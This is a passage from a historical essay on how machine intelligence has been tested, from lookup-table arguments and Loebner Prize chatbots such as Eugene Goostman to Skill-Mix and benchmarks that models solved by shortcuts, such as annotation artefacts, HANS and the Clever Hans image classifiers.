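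Shieber acknowledged that this argument rules out only memorised tables, and he left open whether some other objection to the Turing test might succeed. The argument also depends on questions the machine's makers can't foresee. If the judge keeps to subjects its makers prepared for, a much smaller table can produce an equally impressive transcript. Only the judge knows whether the questions were chosen freely, so Shieber concluded that a transcript proves nothing to anyone else. The psychiatrists who received PARRY's conversations by post were in that position.

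A judge who can ask anything can still be fooled if the machine has outside help. Shieber wrote a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by forwarding each judge's messages to the other. Each judge would be talking to an intelligent person, and the program would pass both tests by Jones's method.

### A pamphlet that can add

Nobody knows how short a program for good conversation could be, so it is hard to compare such a program with a lookup table. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, therefore chose a simpler task, addition, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He imagined a person who can't add sitting in a room with a book, while people outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to total.

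Levesque's Book A lets a person find the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers without adding. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and continues until they reach the total, which is always correct. The book applies the design of Block's machine to arithmetic, and it needs 10^200 entries. Storing only some of them doesn't help, because a table with 10^20 entries would include a random list about once in 10^180 attempts.

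Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten grid of the sums of single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Someone who had never heard of addition could follow it and get every total right. Levesque argued that a person who learned Book B by heart would have learned to add and, with perhaps one more page of instructions, could add any list of numbers, whereas Book A could never be extended this way.

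Levesque also considered an intermediate case, Book C, which uses a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. That is 10^20 sums, which he put at the limit of what anyone could then build. The person looks up the sum of one pair, then adds the next number by looking up another, and so on down the list. Levesque counted this as addition too, done in a number system with ten billion digits instead of ten. If a full table can't be built, the only way to get the totals is to break the problem into pieces, solve them and combine the results, which is what adding means. He accepted that someone could fake the sum of just two ten-digit numbers with the stored table alone.

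Levesque asserts this last part of the argument without proving it, and it has a gap. Suppose a program adds correctly except when all twenty numbers are the same. Only one list in 10^190 is like that, so random testing would never find the fault, but a shopkeeper totalling twenty identical prices would get a wrong answer. Random tests can estimate the share of possible questions a system gets wrong, but not whether its users will ask those questions.

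He also argued that if even addition is hard to fake, unrestricted conversation must be harder. Conversation is more complicated, but while a sum has only one right answer, a person can acceptably respond to a question by changing the subject, and ELIZA and PARRY both relied on this. His argument holds only if the judge notices evasions and insists on an answer.

### What Block's argument does establish

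Block had anticipated the complaint about size. He wrote that his argument "requires only that the machine be logically possible", because his opponents were defining intelligence, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, critics could reject it without having a better one.

Block was less convincing when he argued that the lookup-table machine might also be physically possible. He suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the whole table could fit inside a head. Shieber replied that physics limits the information a region of space can hold, however finely its matter is divided.

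Dennett proposed changing the definition instead, so that an intelligent system must give sensible replies without needing resources that multiply with every extra step of the conversation. Block correctly answered that this is a condition on how the system works inside, so anyone who adds it has accepted his conclusion. But if a judge knows roughly how big a machine can be, a few minutes of free questioning are enough to check the condition without opening the machine. Shieber's summary was that "Block is right, yet Dennett may be too." Their main claims are compatible because Block was discussing what the word "intelligence" means, while his critics were discussing what counts as evidence of it.

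For anyone who has to judge a machine, the useful result is that faking, though always possible in principle, takes more resources as the questions become broader and harder to predict.

| Test | Possible inputs | Could a table hold every answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A published exam with 1,000 fixed questions | 10^3 | Yes, in a small file |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 10^20 | Barely, by Levesque's 2009 estimate |
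| Adding twenty ten-digit numbers | 10^200 | No |
| Replying to any 500 words from a judge | 10^2000 | No |

A machine that cheats with a lookup table needs one more entry for each fixed question added to the exam, but it needs a table 10,000 times larger for each extra word the judge can freely choose.

### Real tests and real systems

Most real tests are much closer to the top of that table than to the bottom. They are short, cover a few subjects, and have a format known in advance. Even a judge who is free to ask anything often begins with a greeting and a question about where the other party lives, and a programmer can prepare for both.

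Real systems don't match either side of Block's comparison. A language model is a program that has learned to predict text by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, on an enormous amount of writing. It can reproduce some passages almost word for word and also compose sentences that nobody has written before. Block foresaw something similar, a hybrid with a fairly small store of conversations and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. He thought it might do as well as most people, who get bored in a long test, misread questions and ramble. The counting argument rules out a pure table, but not a system that has memorised answers to the common questions and handles the rest with rules that usually work.

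There is good evidence that language models do more than look things up. The first part of Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) introduces Block's machine and asks whether the models are more than approximate lookup tables. The second part surveys experiments on the models' behaviour and inner workings, and concludes that they broadly are more than that, with qualifications. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the board game Othello but left out a quarter of the possible games. The model played just as well in the part it had never seen, where a table of past games would have been useless. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts that such results make the lookup-table view highly implausible for the abilities in question, but denies that behaviour alone can settle how a model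 gets its answers.

Being more than a table is a low standard, though. ELIZA also met it, because it could build a reply from a sentence it had never received. To find out how far a model's abilities extend, testers need questions that differ from its training material in a measurable way.

### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind used the counting argument to design such a test, *Skill-Mix* (2023). They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and self-serving bias, each with a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, a program picked a topic and *k* skills at random, and the model had to write a short passage on the topic using all the skills. With five skills there are about 79 million combinations, or nearly 8 billion once the topic is included.

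The passage could have at most *k* − 1 sentences, so a model couldn't simply give each skill its own sentence. One question asked for three sentences on duelling that combined self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is usually true) and common knowledge of physics. OpenAI's GPT-4, then the strongest model, wrote in the voice of a boastful duellist who claimed his victory was as certain as an object falling to the ground. It used four sentences, but corrected this when asked to check. The researchers also took the test themselves, and averaged more than seven minutes on each four-skill question.

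GPT-4 got full marks on 94 per cent of two-skill combinations, 52 per cent with four skills and 29 per cent with six, counting the best of three attempts at each. The open model LLaMA-2-70B-Chat fell from 28 per cent with two skills to 2 per cent with three. Some models had gained marks by naming a skill in the passage instead of using it, so the researchers made a stricter version that gave no credit for this and dropped the 17 most common skills. On this version, GPT-4 scored 12 per cent with five skills and 8 per cent with six.

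Those low scores carry the argument. The researchers wanted to know whether GPT-4 was only a "stochastic parrot", a critics' phrase for a system that stitches together pieces of its training text. They estimated that an average skill on the stricter list appears in at most 1.44 per cent of sentences in a large public collection of text, and an average topic in at most 0.22 per cent. The collection has up to 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently of one another, the expected number of passages showing a given set of five skills on a given topic is at most

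0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

So the text could have contained examples of at most about 7 combinations in every 100, and GPT-4 succeeded on 12. At least 5 of those 12 must have been new to it. With six skills, the text would be expected to contain examples of only about 0.001 combinations in every 100, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8, so nearly all of those 8 were new to it.

The five-skill result is fragile. The researchers checked the independence assumption only for pairs of skills, and writers who like one rhetorical device probably tend to use others. OpenAI had not released GPT-4's training data, which may have been much larger than the public collection. If it were ten times larger, the estimate would rise from 7 in 100 to about 70 in 100, and copying could account for all 12 successes. The six-skill result is much stronger, because the same change would raise its estimate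 only to about 1 in 100. GPT-4 also marked its own answers. Yu and colleagues found that GPT models had a small bias towards answers from their own family, though when five researchers graded answers by hand, they disagreed with one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks.

Unlike Block's table, a table for Skill-Mix could exist. Eight billion short passages would fit on ordinary hard drives, and the test works only because nobody had written them before the models were trained. The researchers released only a tenth of the skills and topics because preliminary results suggested that training on sample answers could raise a model's score.

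A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), studied this kind of training directly. Smaller models trained on passages that combined up to three skills got better at combining four and five, including skills held out of training. They had therefore learned something more general than a set of answers, though part of what they learned may have been specific to this exercise.

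Later experiments found that models can have two skills and still fail to combine them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave open-source models examples of simple tasks and then a task that required combining the skills. The simple examples sometimes made the results worse, because the models had trouble recognising which skills to use and putting them together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that, in most of the pairings tested, the effect of one trained skill survived less than 20 per cent of the time after the model applied another. Testers therefore have to check the combination as well as each skill separately.

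## Chatbot contests from the Loebner Prize to Eugene Goostman (1991–2014)

On 8 November 1991, ten members of the public used terminals in Boston's Computer Museum to judge what the organisers billed as the first real Turing test. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had founded the prize and reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass a full test. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the contest. Several people who had argued about such tests in print also took part. Dennett chaired the prize committee, Weizenbaum sat on it, and Block and Shieber were referees. Shieber described the day in the paper where he named PARRY's finesse.

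### A Turing test without the hard questions

The committee knew that no program of the time could pass for human under unrestricted questioning, so it added two rules. The judges had to keep each conversation to a single topic, chosen in advance by the program's maker, and they had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee found the judges through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little more than typing skills, and picked people with no special knowledge of computer science.

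The organisers had planned for four human participants and conversations of about fifteen minutes. Then some of the rented computers failed, leaving two humans and six programs, and the organisers cut each conversation to about seven minutes to meet press deadlines. Each judge ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between the machines and the people.

On average, the judges ranked both humans above every program, but five of the ten classed the best program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human. Colby's new entry, which talked about unhappy relationships, fooled two judges, and a program imitating a seven-year-old fooled one. Three judges classed Cynthia Clay, who was talking about Shakespeare, as a machine, at least one because they thought no human would know that much about him. In total, the judges made eight errors in sixty verdicts on programs (13 per cent) and three in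 twenty verdicts on humans (15 per cent).

Weintraub's program had "whimsical conversation" as its topic. One judge mentioned a long day and unpleasant weather, said it was time for some fun, and asked for a joke to lift the clouds. The program replied, "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it." It then repeated the remark about fun with the pronouns swapped, asked why the judge needed to say so, and ended with a long groan. A keyword apparently triggered the joke, and the rest was ELIZA's method. When the judge complained that the program was being difficult, "aren't you?", it swapped the pronouns again and produced a sentence ending "aren't i?"

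Nonsense would have looked like a fault in a program discussing burgundy, another of the day's topics. But it is part of whimsy, so here it could pass as deliberate, much as PARRY's had passed for illness. Shieber thought the loophole so neat that Weintraub deserved to win. The judges also had little evidence to judge by. In the three exchanges that Shieber prints, the program took more than a minute to reply. At that pace, it could give only about six replies in seven minutes.

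Weintraub suggested two ways to unmask his program, typing gibberish and repeating a question, but both broke the rule against trickery. The referees had discussed the gibberish trick the night before. Dennett himself had warned in 1985 that restricting judges' questions leads people to badly overrate computers.

The committee and referees decided what counted as a trick by considering what someone might say to a stranger on an aeroplane. By that standard, a judge could ask whether Washington has any zoos, but not whether Washington is bigger than a breadbasket. The second question is the better test because anyone can answer it, but a programmer preparing for a chat about Washington is unlikely to have stored the answer.

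The rule about topics was also hard to apply. When a judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", she answered, "His brooding," while the referees worried about whether the conversation was still about Shakespeare. A person needs wide knowledge even to talk about one subject, but a fixed topic greatly helped the programmers because they knew which keywords to expect.

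Shieber suspected that the scoring had produced some of the errors. The judges knew that at least two of the eight were human, and after the equipment failure there were exactly two. A judge who wrongly put a human among the machines therefore had to put a program among the humans. Epstein replied that this could have forced only two of the errors, and that two judges had ignored the instruction anyway. (He counted two judges who had mistaken a human for a machine, where Shieber has three.) Epstein also pointed out that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above at least one of the humans. Shieber answered that two forced errors were what he had been complaining about. That still leaves six errors, and no rule about the line between humans and machines could have made anyone rank a program above a person. Those judges' errors still count, even though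 PARRY's finesse explains them.

One newspaper headline read "Computer fools half of human panel", and Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett threatened to sue. Epstein concluded instead that the field had made little progress since ELIZA. Shieber also objected to this conclusion. He imagined an annual prize for human flight, founded in 1492 and first won by a man with springs on his shoes. Because the next contest is only a year away, everyone builds bigger springs, and after twenty-five years the organisers announce that the science of flight has made no progress. Nearly all of Loebner's entrants were amateurs, so their programs were poor evidence of what AI researchers had achieved.

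### Winning with a month's work

According to Hutchens (1997), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, the programs did considerably worse in 1995, when the organisers dropped the restrictions. All of that year's judges also worked in or wrote about the computer industry, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from freer questions and how much from better judges.

Weintraub won again, in a contest that had to name a winner. The runner-up, Thomas Whalen, had written a more careful program that played a barely literate night cleaner whose boss suspected him of stealing a radio. The cleaner read no newspapers and missed prime-time television, which gave the program an excuse for not knowing much. It did well on questions about the job and the radio. But when a judge objected to an insult it had just produced, it could only answer "I don't know", "Huh?" and "Beats me". Whalen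 concluded that judges would sooner accept an irrelevant remark than an admission of ignorance. Weizenbaum had wanted programs to reveal their misunderstandings, but doing so lost marks in this contest.

Jason Hutchens, at the University of Western Australia, set out to show how little it took to win. He gave himself the month of February 1996 to write a program called HeX, and began by reading the transcripts of all the earlier contests. He noticed that word-for-word repetition gave programs away more than anything else, and that longer replies seemed more human. HeX worked through a series of methods until one produced a reply:

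1. It looked for keywords with a stored answer that it had not yet used.
2. It checked for tricks that earlier judges had tried, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered with a joke.
3. It strung words together at random, following patterns in text it had processed, and kept the result if it contained enough of the judge's keywords.
4. It fitted the judge's own sentence into one of hundreds of templates.

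For small talk, HeX used its author's name and home town, and complained about the cold after the Australian summer. It won that April, as The Independent's *A-Z of the digital world* reported. Hutchens had written beforehand that if a month's work could beat programs that had taken years, something was wrong with the contest. The published transcripts had also given him a list of the tricks to prepare for, which exposes a weakness in free questioning.

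In 2010 a judge tried one of the methods Weintraub had suggested in 1991, and it misled him. The contest now put a program and a person side by side, in two windows. The judge asked a program called Suzette who it was voting for, meaning for governor of California. It dodged, and he repeated the question over and over. *Suzette, the Most Human Computer* (Wilcox and Wilcox, 2011) explains that the program had scripted moods. It remarked on the repetition, asked him to stop, became angrier, and then acted bored, working towards hanging up. The judge took this for human emotion, although he never got an answer.

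Bruce Wilcox's program Suzette only tied for second place on points in the 20th annual Loebner Prize, but it won because no other program fooled a judge. *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge* (Slashdot, 2010) quotes Wilcox blaming the human whom the judge was comparing with Suzette for being "confusing, vague". His explanation is easier to believe because he had an incentive to credit his own program instead.

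### A boy from Odessa

The most famous claim came four years later, from a contest the University of Reading ran at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, timed for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. The winner, Eugene Goostman, was a chatbot that played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Its developers, led by Vladimir Veselov, had started work on it in 2001. Veselov explained that Eugene could claim to know anything, but "his age also makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything."

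Over the weekend, each of the thirty judges tested all five programs, one in each five-minute round. In every round, the judge typed to a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, knowing that one of them was a machine. The judge could then mark each as human, machine or unsure.

The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that Eugene had convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human. Visiting professor Kevin Warwick declared that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time. Slate (2014) noted that outsiders couldn't check this because the organisers had released neither the transcripts nor the current version of the program.

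Warwick and his colleague Huma Shah later defended the result in *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015). They relied on Turing's 1950 paper, in which he predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying a computer playing the game after five minutes. They read this forecast as a pass mark, so that a machine passes if more than 30 per cent of judges fail to identify it. Turing had also said that the jury should not be experts on machines, which was a fair answer to complaints about lay judges.

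Shieber (2014), in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed*, objected that Turing was predicting how far programs would have got by about 2000, not setting a standard for passing. To pass, a program must leave judges doing no better than chance, a level that language models reached only in the 2020s. Two-thirds of the judges had identified Eugene as a machine, so at most it had fulfilled Turing's prediction, fourteen years late. Temtsin and colleagues add that Turing's standard for the three-way game was how often questioners go wrong when a man pretends to be a woman. The organisers had not measured this.

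Even by the organisers' own rule, which required more than 30 per cent, Eugene passed by a single judge. If nine judges had failed to identify it as a machine, the figure would have been exactly 30 per cent. A program's rate also varies greatly between events. Cleverbot had supposedly passed the test in 2011 by convincing 59 per cent of judges, according to Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test*. In London it convinced 7 per cent.

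Even Ray Kurzweil, who had publicly bet $20,000 for charity that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, turned down the congratulations and called the announcement premature.

### What the judges had actually decided

Warwick and Shah's paper included the ten conversations in which Eugene had escaped detection, along with each judge's verdict. These verdicts, and the paper's remarks on the other twenty judges, give the following count:

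| Verdict on Eugene | Verdict on the person | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | 2 |
| Human | Human | 4 |
| Unsure | Machine | 1 |
| Unsure | Unsure | 1 |
| Unsure | Human | 2 |
| Machine | Human | 17 |
| Machine | Unsure | 1 |
| Machine | Machine | 2 |

Only six of the 30 judges (20 per cent) had called Eugene human. The other four counted as fooled were unsure, so the university's announcement was false. The organisers could still argue that an unsure judge has not made the right identification, which Turing's wording allows. Counting every judge who failed to identify both parties correctly would raise the figure to 43 per cent, though Warwick and Shah preferred the lower number.

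But in Turing's game the questioner must say which party is which. Only two of the thirty judges got the pair the wrong way round. Four called both parties human, although they knew that one was a machine. If every judge had been forced to choose, the three whose verdicts favoured Eugene would presumably have been wrong, along with about half of the seven who gave both parties the same verdict, assuming those seven tossed a coin. That makes about six or seven wrong judges, or roughly 22 per cent. Depending on the coin tosses, the total could have been anywhere from three to ten.

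The ten conversations are short, with four to nine replies from Eugene in each. One judge asked what it had eaten for breakfast, and it refused to answer "such a provocative question". Another asked about its weekend, and it replied, "Let's get on with our conversation!" In all ten, Eugene asked where the judge came from, usually in one of three stock wordings. Each judge met Eugene only once, so none could notice the pattern, but it is obvious to anyone who reads the transcripts together.

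Eugene's foreignness seems to have helped it more than its age did. Four of the six judges who called it human classed it as a non-native speaker of English, which would excuse both its grammar and its misunderstandings. Critics blamed its age for the judges' leniency, but the transcripts only partly support this. Eugene gave its age in just one of the ten conversations, and one judge took it for an adult native speaker.

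The judges also tended to put their best questions to the person rather than the chatbot. One asked the person how many left hands she had. She replied that she had the same number as right hands, and the judge marked her as a machine and gave her 20 points out of 100 for humanlike conversation. The same judge asked Eugene about its guinea pig, the weather and its favourite place, and was unsure whether it was human. Another judge asked the person why drownings rise with ice-cream sales, but tried a pun on Eugene.

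### Questions that worked

In June 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried a public version of Eugene Goostman and exposed it with his first question, whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. It said that it couldn't make a choice right now and asked where he was from. *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* also records its reply when Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has: "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It gave the same answer for an ant.

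The shoebox question is essentially the breadbasket question, which the Boston rules had excluded. It can expose a program posing as a 13-year-old from Odessa because a real 13-year-old would know the answer. Aaronson remarked that he had known about camels' legs at that age. One silly answer proves little, since a bored teenager might give it on purpose. The follow-up was stronger evidence, because a teenager joking about camels is unlikely to make the identical joke about ants. Aaronson may have been talking to an older version, and he knew that it was a program, but the judges in London could have asked the same questions. They had to be courteous because some of the hidden people might be children, but asking a child about camels would not have broken that rule.

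Many judges made small talk and accepted changes of subject, as people do with strangers. They had five minutes for two simultaneous conversations, which one judge, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, estimated left four or five exchanges with each party. A judge who politely answered Eugene's question about where they lived had less time to ask their own. Warwick and Shah noticed that Eugene often did worse when the judge kept control of the conversation.

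Technical knowledge alone was not enough to identify a chatbot. One of the six judges who called Eugene human was an expert on robotics. This judge asked for its height, weight, sex, age and qualifications, all questions that a programmer can prepare for or a person can decline to answer. When Eugene cited its grandfather's advice against volunteering information, the judge went on to the next item. In 1991, by contrast, people who recognised ELIZA's tricks had easily picked out the programs. Judges do better when they know how chatbots fail and ask questions that make them fail.

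Veselov acknowledged that the conditions of the contest had made the task simpler, and summed up the result as "No scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise". Levesque had already proposed a test in which a program could not change the subject. It used Winograd schemas, short common-sense questions for which the program had to pick one of two answers.

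## Benchmarks solved by shortcuts (2011–2020)

Levesque published the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, meant to be easy to mark and hard to game. In its best-known item, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because "it" is too large, and the program has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. The answer is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it the suitcase. People work this out without noticing any ambiguity, apparently because they know how things fit into containers.

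A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The program gets one sentence from each pair at random. If it always chooses the noun closest to the pronoun, it will be right about half the time, no better than guessing, because the closest noun is the same in both sentences but the right answer is not. Any clue outside the changed words fails for the same reason. Levesque also ruled out pairs in which the changed word gave the answer away by itself. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant is too easy, since pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast is also too easy, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

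*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is a history of the test co-written by two of its creators. Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences. In the only contest, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 per cent on a preliminary set of pronoun problems. In 2018, systems based on Google's language model BERT did no better on one version of the test than a program that always gives the most common answer. Scores on the standard set then rose to 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and 90.1 per cent that November, compared with about 95 per cent for people.

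Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving Winograd schemas doesn't show common sense, let alone intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in February 2011, predicting that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence.

By 2019 machines were good at a narrow type of sentence, but nobody could say exactly how much of their score came from common sense and how much from tricks. Reviewers found that 37 of the 273 sentences broke the rule against sentences that could be solved from words that often appear together. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs more often than trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average only 57 per cent. Other critics blamed lenient scoring and knowledge leaking in from the training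 text, and found that scores dropped significantly when they corrected for all of these problems. The successful systems had also trained on problems of this kind, whereas the designers had wanted to test programs presented as able to handle pronouns in general.

### How a shortcut works

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. A made-up example shows how much a single word can help a program. The program is given 300 pairs of sentences and has to decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. There are 100 pairs of each kind, and people tend to use the word "not" when they write contradictions.

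| Correct label | Second sentence contains "not" | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 80 | 20 |
| Follows | 20 | 80 |
| Neither | 20 | 80 |

Suppose a program ignores the first sentence and checks only whether the second contains "not". If it does, the program answers "contradiction" and is right 80 times out of 120. Otherwise it answers "follows" and is right 80 times out of 180. It gets 160 of the 300 pairs right, or 53 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. If it could also use a second cue, such as the length of the second sentence, that separated the other two labels perfectly, its score would rise to 80 per cent.

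Testing a program on items kept out of its training, the usual guard against memorised answers, does not expose this shortcut, because the same writers produced those items and "not" predicts contradictions there too. The shortcut stops working only when someone makes "not" equally common in each kind of sentence. If it appeared in 40 sentences of each of the three kinds, answering "contradiction" whenever it appeared would be right 33 per cent of the time.

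Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small neural network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have separated them by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended rule.

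### Answers from half the question

The made-up test imitates a real task, natural language inference, which researchers long used to measure how well programs understood language. A program receives a premise and a hypothesis and must label the hypothesis as following from the premise (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction) or doing neither (neutral). Researchers built two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, by paying online workers to write one hypothesis of each kind for every premise.

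Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not judge how premise and hypothesis were related, but it still labelled 67 per cent of SNLI correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34 per cent. On MultiNLI the classifier scored about 53 per cent, against 35 per cent for the most common label.

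The workers saved effort by falling into habits, which left patterns known as annotation artefacts. They often contradicted a premise with "nobody" or "sleeping", since sleeping rules out almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the pictures behind the premises showed dogs. Neutral sentences tended to be longer because workers added a reason or purpose that the premise didn't mention. For entailments they chose general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". The workers' instructions used both words in an example, which described two dogs running through a field as animals outdoors. No single word was very common, so the classifier had to combine many weak cues. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) notes that another group tested ten inference datasets in this way and, on six of them, beat the score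 from always guessing the most common label.

To find out whether models given both premise and hypothesis relied on the same cues, Gururangan and colleagues separated the items their hypothesis-only classifier got right from those it got wrong. One leading model scored 93 per cent on the first group and 73 per cent on the second. The team reasonably concluded that researchers had overestimated progress. But the 73 per cent is also evidence that the model used the premise, because a model with only the classifier's cues would have got nearly all of those items wrong.

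A more extreme case came from a test in which a program reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two unstated assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The program must decide whether the argument assumes that other search engines redirect to Google or that they don't. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) were surprised that BERT's best run scored 77 per cent, just below the 80 per cent average of people without training in the task.

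Even with the claim and the reason hidden, BERT's best run reached 71 per cent. The word "not" was the strongest single cue. In the whole dataset, 64 per cent of items had it in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was right 61 per cent of the time. In the test items, it was right only 52 per cent of the time. A program that chose the assumption with "not" in those items and guessed on the rest would have scored about 52 per cent, so BERT must have combined "not" with other cues.

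Niven and Kao removed these cues by adding a second version of every item with the opposite claim. If the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other assumption is correct. A program that ignores the claim picks the same assumption both times and gets exactly one of the two right. BERT averaged 50 per cent on this expanded test, and its best run reached 53. Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned nothing about understanding arguments.

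The test's makers had come close to discovering this. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reports that when they added such twins to the training data, their models did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that no model could solve the test just by looking at which words occurred. Niven and Kao's result suggests that the twins had cancelled the word cues, leaving the models with nothing else to use.

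### Matching words instead of meanings

A model that reads both sentences can still use a crude rule to compare them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. The rule gives the right answer for the premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor advised the lawyer", but the wrong one for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". MultiNLI's training data had 2,158 items that supported the rule and only 261 that contradicted it.

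Their test, HANS, has 30,000 items built from templates. It covers this rule and two narrower ones. One accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, and the other accepts any complete phrase or clause in it, so it would infer from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" that the actor slept. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its items.

McCoy and colleagues used HANS to test four models that did well on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84 per cent there. The models almost always got an item right when a rule gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10 per cent when it gave the wrong one. BERT scored zero when the subject and object changed places. Scores so far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing are strong evidence that the models were following a particular wrong rule. Online workers found HANS hard too and averaged 76 per cent, but they did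 equally well on both kinds of item, so they weren't following the rules. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent.

Two years earlier, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) had found a similar weakness in programs that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading program correctly answered John Elway. When Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of the passage saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the program changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

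They produced these sentences in four steps:

1. A program replaced names, numbers and other words in the question with similar or opposite ones.
2. It chose a false answer of the right type.
3. It combined the altered question and the false answer into a statement.
4. Paid workers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that really did contradict the right answer.

For each question, Jia and Liang tried several of these sentences on a model and kept the one that lowered its score most. The average score of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 on F1, a scale out of 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words. People's scores also fell, from 93 to 80, mainly because anyone who answers several versions of a question is likely to get one wrong. In a fairer comparison, with one randomly chosen sentence added for each question, people lost 3 points and the models lost 29 on average.

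### A watermark and a hospital

Image classifiers also used shortcuts. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) named such models after the horse in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. On a well-known collection of 9,963 photographs, they compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of system that summarises small patches of an image. The two scored almost the same at recognising horses, 82 and 80 out of 100.

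To see what each system relied on, the researchers traced its score for a picture back to the pixels that contributed most. For the network, these pixels lay on the horse and rider. For the older classifier, many lay in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the organisers had collected the pictures automatically from the photo site Flickr, and neither they nor the contestants noticed the tags for years.

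Some retellings wrongly blame a deep network for the horse error. The network used a different shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected individual pictures, and found it only after a program sorted the network's decisions into groups.

The medical case is more serious, and retellings often exaggerate it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. They measured how often it ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

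Much of the higher score came from a difference in how often radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia at the two institutions: 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1 per cent of the NIH ones. A rule that ignored the picture and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would score 0.861. The researchers trained a separate network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time for both institutions. One clue was a metal marker that technicians put in the corner of the picture, though most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

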